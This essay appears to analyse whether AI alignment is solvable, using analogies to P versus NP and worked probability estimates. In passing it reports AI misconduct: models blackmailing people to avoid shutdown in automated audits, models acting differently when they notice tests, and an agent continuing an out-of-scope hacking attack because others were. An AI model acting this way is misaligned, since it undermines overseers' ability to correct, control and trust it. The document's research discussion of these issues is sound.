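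The survey numbers aren't very consistent, even as estimates of catastrophe. AI Impacts asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median answer was 5%. Another group was asked about the same outcome *caused by human inability to control AI*, and its median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

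The extreme estimates have the same limitation. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. Yampolskiy thinks that people can't control highly capable AI, but he also argues that even if alignment were possible, unaligned systems might be more capable and outcompete the aligned ones. So his 99% isn't an estimate of the chance that alignment is impossible.

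### Hubinger and Leike

The newest case against solvability, Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), is more limited than its title suggests. Großmann grants that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but considers it impossible to guarantee in general that a system will stay aligned in whatever situations it meets. This leaves open whether an aligned system could exist.

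Most other researchers argue about how difficult alignment is. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a widely used scale that runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP in between. The P versus NP label is ambiguous. If alignment is as hard as *settling* P versus NP, it may be possible but take generations. If it is as hard as finding a fast algorithm for 3SAT, most complexity theorists would move it to "impossible". Another scale, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, describes its hardest cases as probably impossible "in practice, if not in principle", which combines two claims that people need to distinguish.

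Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, used Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. He thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo, and he is somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, although he thinks it could be close. He also estimated the chance that each of three ways of going wrong becomes a catastrophic problem:

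| What could go wrong | Estimate in early 2024 | Late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training by trial and error brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, favors systems that seek power | 20–25% | No new figure, but still his main worry |

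Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence is automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get a model to misbehave and another grades the result. Anthropic's models improved a lot on this measure between May and November 2025. One kind of misbehavior, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to nearly zero after the company added some fairly simple training data. Leike admits that the measure is very imperfect, partly because models sometimes notice they are being tested, but he thinks this explains little of the improvement.

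Hubinger and Leike agree on most of the facts. Both think current models are fairly well aligned, and both say nobody has solved the problem of overseeing systems people can no longer understand. They differ mainly on how much we can infer about that problem from the success so far. Hubinger thinks we can infer little, because the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch. His position resembles the case against Mertens's conjecture, which had passed every check people could run.

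Leike replies that people need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, so they don't have to align a superintelligence directly. He argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could such a model. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that alignment is possible, so it can't be evidence for that. A commenter also objects that closely related models would tend to make the same mistakes, leaving no independent researchers to catch them.

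Some evidence since January is less encouraging. Großmann cites METR's investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the AI agents wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that others were doing it and it should continue.

Barak and Aaronson are complexity theorists who also work on alignment. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In October 2026 Aaronson urged mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies on "figuring out alignment", and he discussed the subject on a podcast with Yampolskiy. He has argued for a probability of about 1% that P = NP, but he gave no corresponding number for alignment in his posts that month.

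### Ellen's criticism

Remmelt Ellen thinks the field has never properly examined its belief that alignment is possible. In Ellen's experience, researchers usually state this belief in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, and rarely explain which principles they mean by "in principle". Ellen says they also rely on the word of the field's founders. When researchers think of a new way for AI to go wrong, they propose a fix, find the flaw in it and propose another, but seldom ask whether the danger can be controlled at all.

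Ellen adds that engineers mostly hear about solved problems, which makes problems in general look more solvable than they are. For example, designers of distributed databases wanted every copy of the data to agree and the system to keep answering even when the network between copies failed. Someone eventually proved that no design can do all of this.

Even some of the most pessimistic organizations seem to believe that alignment is solvable. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position that AI development should stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. Setting that condition suggests that the institute's researchers think the problem can be solved.

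Ellen has a point about the one-sentence claims, because the arguments for possibility in the previous section are informal or prove only that an aligned system exists as a mathematical object. But her complaint about proposing fixes is weaker. Trying to build an example is a normal way to test an existence claim, and repeated failure to build one is also evidence.

Ellen also asks which way researchers' beliefs would move if they investigated the question with an open mind, and implies that they would become less confident. Anyone who is nearly certain of something can move much further down than up, including a complexity theorist who is 99.9% sure that P ≠ NP, so this asymmetry doesn't show that the researchers or the theorist are overconfident. But someone who expects an investigation to lower their credence on average should lower it now.

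### Does the criticism apply to P ≠ NP?

AI researchers' views on whether alignment is solvable rest largely on intuition and authority. Complexity theorists also rely on intuition and on what their teachers told them, and Lipton complains that hardly anyone now tries to prove P = NP. But outsiders can check other support for the belief that P ≠ NP, such as the Cook–Levin theorem and the fact that known algorithms stop exactly where hardness proofs begin. Leike's audits also offer more than intuition or authority, but they cover systems that people can still understand, and researchers disagree about the ones beyond human understanding.

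Complexity theorists also have barrier results that explain why their methods fail, while alignment researchers have few such results. In AE Studio's survey, alignment researchers were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, such as provably safe designs. This gives some support to Ellen's claim that few of them examine the limits of what is possible.

The two fields also differ in who joins them. You can have a good career in complexity theory whichever way you think P versus NP will go, but someone who is convinced that alignment is impossible has little reason to spend years looking for a method. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers are evenly split on whether alignment is possible. If 20% of the believers and 2% of the doubters go into alignment research, the field will have 100 believers and 10 doubters. A poll of alignment researchers would then find that 91% think alignment is possible,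 compared with 50% of the original group. People who write papers on impossibility are also self-selected, but in the other direction.

The belief that alignment is possible therefore has weaker support than P ≠ NP, and probably weaker than the 3SUM conjecture had before 2026. Theorists had at least stated the 3SUM conjecture precisely and spent decades trying to beat the limit it set, and it still turned out to be false.

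## Applying the method to alignment, with a worked estimate

Mathematicians who trust an unproven conjecture usually have a fixed statement, instances to check, a way to verify an answer and a record of comparable cases. Complexity theorists also have thousands of equivalent problems that people have attacked separately. Alignment researchers have weaker versions of some of these advantages and lack others.

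### What carries over from mathematics

The meaning of the Riemann hypothesis was beyond dispute before a proof arrived. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report adding a formal statement of it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. When Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof, the Lean community put that statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement.

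The wording of alignment is much less settled. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen notes that "stays safe" might mean that a system's preferences include not killing us all, or that the chance of the system ever making the planet unlivable stays below some limit. A system could meet the first standard and fail the second through side effects that nobody monitored. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) sets a much lower bar, a significant chance that anyone survives at all. People would recognize that outcome, but nobody has turned it into a formal statement about a program.

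Großmann adds that people can change the standard after the fact. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Everyone would have called the system aligned at the time. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged by consequences could call the same system misaligned. Choosing the standard in advance, as mathematicians do, prevents this. But people who choose different standards are then giving credences to different statements, so it makes no sense to average their credences.

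Alignment researchers do have instances to check, because they can train a model and watch what it does. But present systems are instances only of the weaker claim that people can align systems whose work they can judge. Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that failures may be concentrated among systems nobody has tested yet. Suppose training can make a model play one of four characters: a good or bad AI from fiction, or a good or bad version of what the model predicts a real superintelligence would be like. A weak model plays the predicted characters badly, so training favors the fictional ones, and a fictional villain is easy to spot. As models become more capable, training starts to favor the predicted characters.

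The random model predicted that any counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be among the smallest numbers, which people had already checked. Hubinger argues that alignment failures will appear in later systems, much as the counterexamples to Mertens's conjecture lie beyond the numbers people had checked. His argument isn't a calculation and could be wrong, but nobody has a better model that would put the failures among today's systems.

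Another difficulty, which number theorists never face, is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests later refused harmful requests more often in such tests.

Researchers can partly get around this with "model organisms", which are models they deliberately make misaligned. Because they know which flaw they planted, they can count how often a detection method finds it. These counts may not apply to flaws that nobody planted.

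Nothing like the Cook–Levin theorem connects the parts of alignment. Hubinger lists several lines of research, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), scalable oversight (using AI help to supervise work that people can't judge alone) and control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do). A breakthrough in one wouldn't automatically solve the others, and people may need several together. Failures in these lines of research therefore don't add up to one large failed search, as failures on NP-complete problems do.

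The impossibility results are just as disconnected. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) mentions proofs that no way of combining people's preferences meets several natural fairness conditions at once. The paper itself is about training that can make an output rarer but never impossible, and about filters with limited computing power. Neither kind of result implies the other, and neither shows that aligned AI can't exist. They most resemble the barrier results for P versus NP, because each rules out a guarantee from one family of methods.

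The comparison fails most clearly in verification, because no proof checker can confirm that a formal definition captures what people meant. Suppose somebody defines a cleaning robot as aligned if its dust sensor reads zero at the end of the day. A proof checker could confirm that the robot always meets this definition, but the proof would be just as valid if the robot taped over the sensor.

This step needed human judgment even for the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's first criterion was that the statement itself was correct, and it relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted it. They could compare it with definitions that mathematicians had used for more than a century. Alignment has no standard definition to compare a formal one with. Großmann raises the same difficulty about *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal. It would prove quantitative safety guarantees from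 a specification and a model of the world, so the guarantees hold only if both are right.

Mathematicians have a record of hundreds of settled conjectures, but alignment researchers have no settled case of what they are trying to predict. They could still track how accurate their predictions are on smaller questions. Hubinger's 2024 estimates of how particular kinds of training might go wrong are a start, since later models provide some evidence about them.

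### An estimate for A and C

The calculation below covers statement A, that a highly capable and reliably aligned AI system could exist, and statement C, that people could find a method for building one and have good grounds to trust it before they rely on it. "Reliably" here means that the system has less than a 1% chance of ever causing a catastrophe. All the inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

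C implies A, so only three cases are possible. Suppose that, before anyone had done any research, you gave 50% to C being true, 25% to A being true without C, and 25% to A being false. Your starting credences are then 75% in A and 50% in C.

The next step accounts for the two failed searches in the same way as for P versus NP. Let q be the chance that researchers would have found a method by now if C is true, and r the chance that someone would have proved C impossible by now if C is false.

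This estimate uses a low value, q = 0.2, because little work has been done and the systems that a method has to work on don't exist yet, which makes it hard to have good grounds for trusting any method. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. If the field grew steadily, that comes to about 1,800 person-years of work over the four years, or about 45 full careers.

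Even fewer people have looked for an impossibility proof. Ellen writes that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy bet tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists, while a few million might pay for a serious look at whether none does. A valid proof would also need a formal definition of alignment, which nobody has. Yao announced in 2025 that a Lean check of the core theorems in "The Alignment Trap" was in progress, but a successful check wouldn't establish that the theorems are about alignment in the ordinary sense. The estimate therefore uses r = 0.1.

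| Case | Starting credence | Chance of no answer yet | Product | Credence now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C is true | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 47% |
| A is true, C is false | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 26% |
| A is false | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 26% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.85. The first two cases add up to 74% for A, and C alone gets 47%. After 25 years of research, the credences have fallen by only one point for A and three points for C.

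The searches matter so little here because neither has been thorough. With q = 0.9, which many theorists would consider modest for P versus NP, the credence in C would fall from 50% to 10%. Rice's theorem doesn't change the result, because the theorem holds whether or not C is true.

In each row below, one input varies while the others keep their original values. The results are in the same order as the inputs.

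| Input | Value used | Values tried | Credence in A | Credence in C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting credence in A | 0.75 | 0.3 to 0.95 | 28% to 95% | 18% to 61% |
| Chance of C if A is true | 0.67 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 75% to 73% | 14% to 65% |
| q | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.6 | 76% to 65% | 52% to 31% |
| r | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 72% to 81% | 45% to 62% |

If all four vary at once, A can be anywhere from 17% to 97%, and C from 3% to 92%.

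In the second row, someone who thinks that an aligned system would probably come with a method for building it ends up slightly *less* confident in A, because for them the failure to find a method is also some evidence that no aligned system is possible. That failure is hardly evidence about A for someone who thinks people might never find the method anyway.

### The choice of reference class

The result depends mostly on the starting credences. These usually come from a base rate, so they depend on which past cases you think alignment resembles.

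Optimists tend to compare alignment to engineering feats. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) lists 11 great achievements of scientific and technical fields, with a median completion time of 75 years. Davidson was estimating when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost, and considered this list the most relevant comparison. The class is called "ambitious but feasible technology", which is reasonable for forecasting when something will be achieved if experts already agree that it is feasible. But using the class to decide whether alignment is solvable assumes that it is.

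Pessimists about alignment can cite perpetual motion, which is on Ellen's list of impossible goals along with the perfect distributed database and a particular way of uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics. According to Ellen, people worked on these for decades or longer until somebody found a contradiction between the requirements. The list's 100% failure rate can't be used to estimate how often such goals fail, because Ellen included only failures.

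Hardness assumptions are a third possibility. They rule algorithms out, so C corresponds to the assumption being false. Of the nine prominent statements that researchers settled in 2026, five were hardness assumptions, and three of those were false, which suggests an estimate of 60%. If you could count all the hardness assumptions that theorists rely on, including those nobody has refuted, the false share might be more like 10%.

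The next table shows the results of the same calculation for each of these starting credences in C, with r = 0.1. The 90% and 5% are guesses at the credences someone who chose those classes might give.

| Reference class | Starting credence in C | After the searches, q = 0.2 | With q from 0.02 to 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering feats | 90% | 89% | 91% to 80% |
| Prominent hardness assumptions of 2026 | 60% | 57% | 62% to 40% |
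| All hardness assumptions, if one in ten is false | 10% | 9% | 11% to 5% |
| Perpetual motion and similar goals | 5% | 4% | 5% to 2% |

Changing the reference class moves the estimate from 89% to 4%, while changing q by a factor of 30 never moves it by more than 22 percentage points. Two people could therefore agree about everything alignment researchers have tried and still disagree about whether alignment is likely to be solvable, because one used aircraft as the reference class and the other used perpetual motion.

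Averaging the classes doesn't solve this. The four starting credences average about 41%, but listing database design as a separate class, also at 5%, would lower the average to 34% without any new evidence about AI.

It is more useful to ask why each class turned out as it did. Perpetual motion machines would break a known law of physics. Nobody has identified a law that an aligned AI system would break, and the informal arguments that one exists have serious gaps, so perpetual motion is a poor guide to A. Flight is a better one, because aircraft had to meet difficult requirements that turned out not to conflict.

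Flight is a worse guide to C, because aircraft developers learned a great deal from crashes, whereas C requires good grounds for trusting the system before anyone relies on it.

Algorithms with no practical use disproved the three hardness assumptions that fell in 2026. Someone might similarly find a method that meets a formal definition of alignment but takes too long to apply, or works only for systems that nobody wants. C would then be true in principle, but the method wouldn't help people building AI.

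### Years of trying without a track record

Davidson's method is meant for problems like this, which people have worked on for a long time and for which there is no list of closely comparable cases. Imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort went into the research and that it hasn't succeeded yet. What should they expect now?

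The oldest answer is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. The rule adds two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without, so the probability of a sunrise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AI, the 64 years up to 2020 were all failures, so the chance of success would be 1/66 in the next year and 20% by the end of 2036.

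Davidson rejects this because in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. If you count months instead of years, the chance of success within ten years becomes 99%.

Davidson's rule lets you choose how hard the problem looks at the start. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is

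1 / (N + n/v).

The number v controls how quickly failures lower your estimated chance of success. Suppose you start at 1/100 and see 50 failures. With v = 1 the estimate falls to 1/150, with v = 0.1 it falls to 1/600, and with v = 10 it falls only to 1/105. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

For N, Davidson's central choice is 300. With v = 1, the calculation for 2036 goes like this:

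1. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364, so the chance of another failure is 363/364.
2. The chance of failure in the year after that is 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 in the sixteenth year.
3. When you multiply these, almost everything cancels and leaves 363/379, or 95.8%.
4. The chance of success by the end of 2036 is therefore about 4%.

(Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, after giving weight to versions that count researchers or computing power instead of years.)

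The same calculation also works for alignment. Suppose research began in 2001 and has gone 25 years without finding a trusted method. With N = 300 again, the chance of finding one next year is 1/325. The chance is about 7% within 25 years and about 24% within 100 years. This assumes that 2005 and 2025 were equally productive, which is hard to defend for a field that doubled in size between 2022 and 2025. When Davidson measured effort in researcher-years, his central estimate for 2036 doubled from 4% to 8%.

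Choosing N again means choosing a reference class. One of Davidson's four classes was notable mathematical conjectures, which AI Impacts' data gave a chance of about 1/170 a year of being solved. Davidson thought this class had the best data but was the least informative, because solving a conjecture probably isn't much like developing AI. Anyone who uses conjectures to predict alignment makes a similar trade, accepting a less informative class in exchange for better data.

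We also can't use Davidson's rule to judge whether success is possible, because every version of it gives eventual success a probability of 1. With v = 1, the chance of failing for n years in a row is (N − 1)/(N + n − 1), which approaches zero as n grows. For N = 300, it is 23% after 1,000 years and 0.3% after 100,000. Someone who doubts that success is possible therefore has to set aside a separate probability for "never".

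Davidson does this in an extension of the model, which starts with a 20% probability that AI of this kind is impossible and raises it with each year of failure. The middle column below gives Davidson's results for 64 years, and the last column applies the same calculation to 25 years of alignment research.

| Chance of success in the first year | "Never" after 64 years of AI research | "Never" after 25 years of alignment research |
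| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/1000 | 21% | 20% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 21% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 24% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 27% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 49% |

This is the failed-search formula again, with q = n/(N + n − 1). The q of 0.2 in the estimate for C corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1/100. For any first-year chance in Davidson's preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, the probability of "never" after 25 years is still close to its starting value of 20%, which Davidson set by intuition. So the method is a sensible way to turn years of effort into a value of q, but it doesn't provide the prior for solvability.

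### Engineering, choice and precision

Many people who work on AI would object that alignment is engineering and that nobody waits for a theorem before building a bridge. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* makes this objection using the example of geopolitical stability. Großmann makes it in more detail, arguing that a group of AI systems may not be aligned even if every system in it is. In one study that Großmann cites, teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Alignment would then have to be established again for groups of systems, and again when those groups interact with people and institutions.

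Engineering also depends on claims that are true or false. For example, no amount of improvement will produce a perpetual motion machine. An ongoing task can also be stated as a claim, such as that people could keep the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe below 0.01% for a century. That claim is vaguer than P ≠ NP, but it is definite enough to assign a credence to.

So the question of solvability remains, but the objection shows that C is too narrow for anyone who cares about society as a whole. The objection is also right that engineers learn from a collapsed bridge how to build better ones, whereas a single counterexample refutes a conjecture for good. Treating every failure of a current model as a counterexample to alignment therefore takes the comparison with mathematics too far.

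Another objection is that solvability depends on which systems people choose to build. Melo and colleagues described how to construct provably aligned systems, and concluded that alignment should be part of a system's design rather than imposed afterwards. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, level nine means that nobody can align deep learning systems, so people need a completely different kind of AI. Only level ten is "impossible". At level nine, C could be true of some other kind of AI but false of everything that AI companies currently make.

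Complexity theorists deal with this by specifying which problem they mean. 2SAT is easy and 3SAT seems to be hard, so they don't ask whether "satisfiability with some number of literals per clause" is hard. People who discuss alignment can do the same by giving one credence that it is solvable for at least one AI design and another that it is solvable for deep learning. If your credence in C is 47%, and you think a method that works for some design has an even chance of also working for deep learning, your second credence is about 24%.

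This reply saves the method, but the objection still rules out any single number for "alignment". Alignment also differs from computational problems in a way that favors the optimists, because people could decide to build only the systems they know how to align, whereas an airline with a hard scheduling problem can't switch to an easy problem like 2SAT. Whether people would do so depends on companies and governments, and the estimate doesn't cover that.

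The same post describes another choice, about how much a method has to achieve. One standard is that it keeps working however capable the system becomes. A lower one, which is all Leike's plan needs, is that it works on a system capable enough to reduce the danger from all the others, for instance by doing alignment research. Anyone who gives a credence without saying which standard they mean could be off by a large factor even if they make no mistake about AI.

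The last objection is that numbers like 47% are falsely precise. Davidson acknowledged this problem in the report, writing that precision beyond one significant figure isn't meaningful, that others could reasonably choose values for N at least three times larger or smaller, and that plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

The usual defense of numerical estimates is that a vague claim like "alignment is probably solvable" also depends on a prior, a view of the search and a choice of reference class, without stating them. Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to notice. Someone who gives A 60% and C 70% has made a mistake, because C can't be more likely than A. The mistake would be much harder to notice if they had called one "likely" and the other "quite possible".

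This defense justifies doing the calculation but not trusting its answer. Changing the inputs showed that the search has hardly affected the estimate so far and that the choice of reference class affects it greatly, which would have been hard to see without numbers. But the 47% is as uncertain as its inputs, which allow anything from 3% to 92%. Williams's 70% for ETH was also a rough guess, but it came from years of work on a precise statement, and people could score it in October 2026. A credence in C will be much harder to score. It will remain a guess unless someone finds a method that others have good grounds to trust, or proves that there isn't one.
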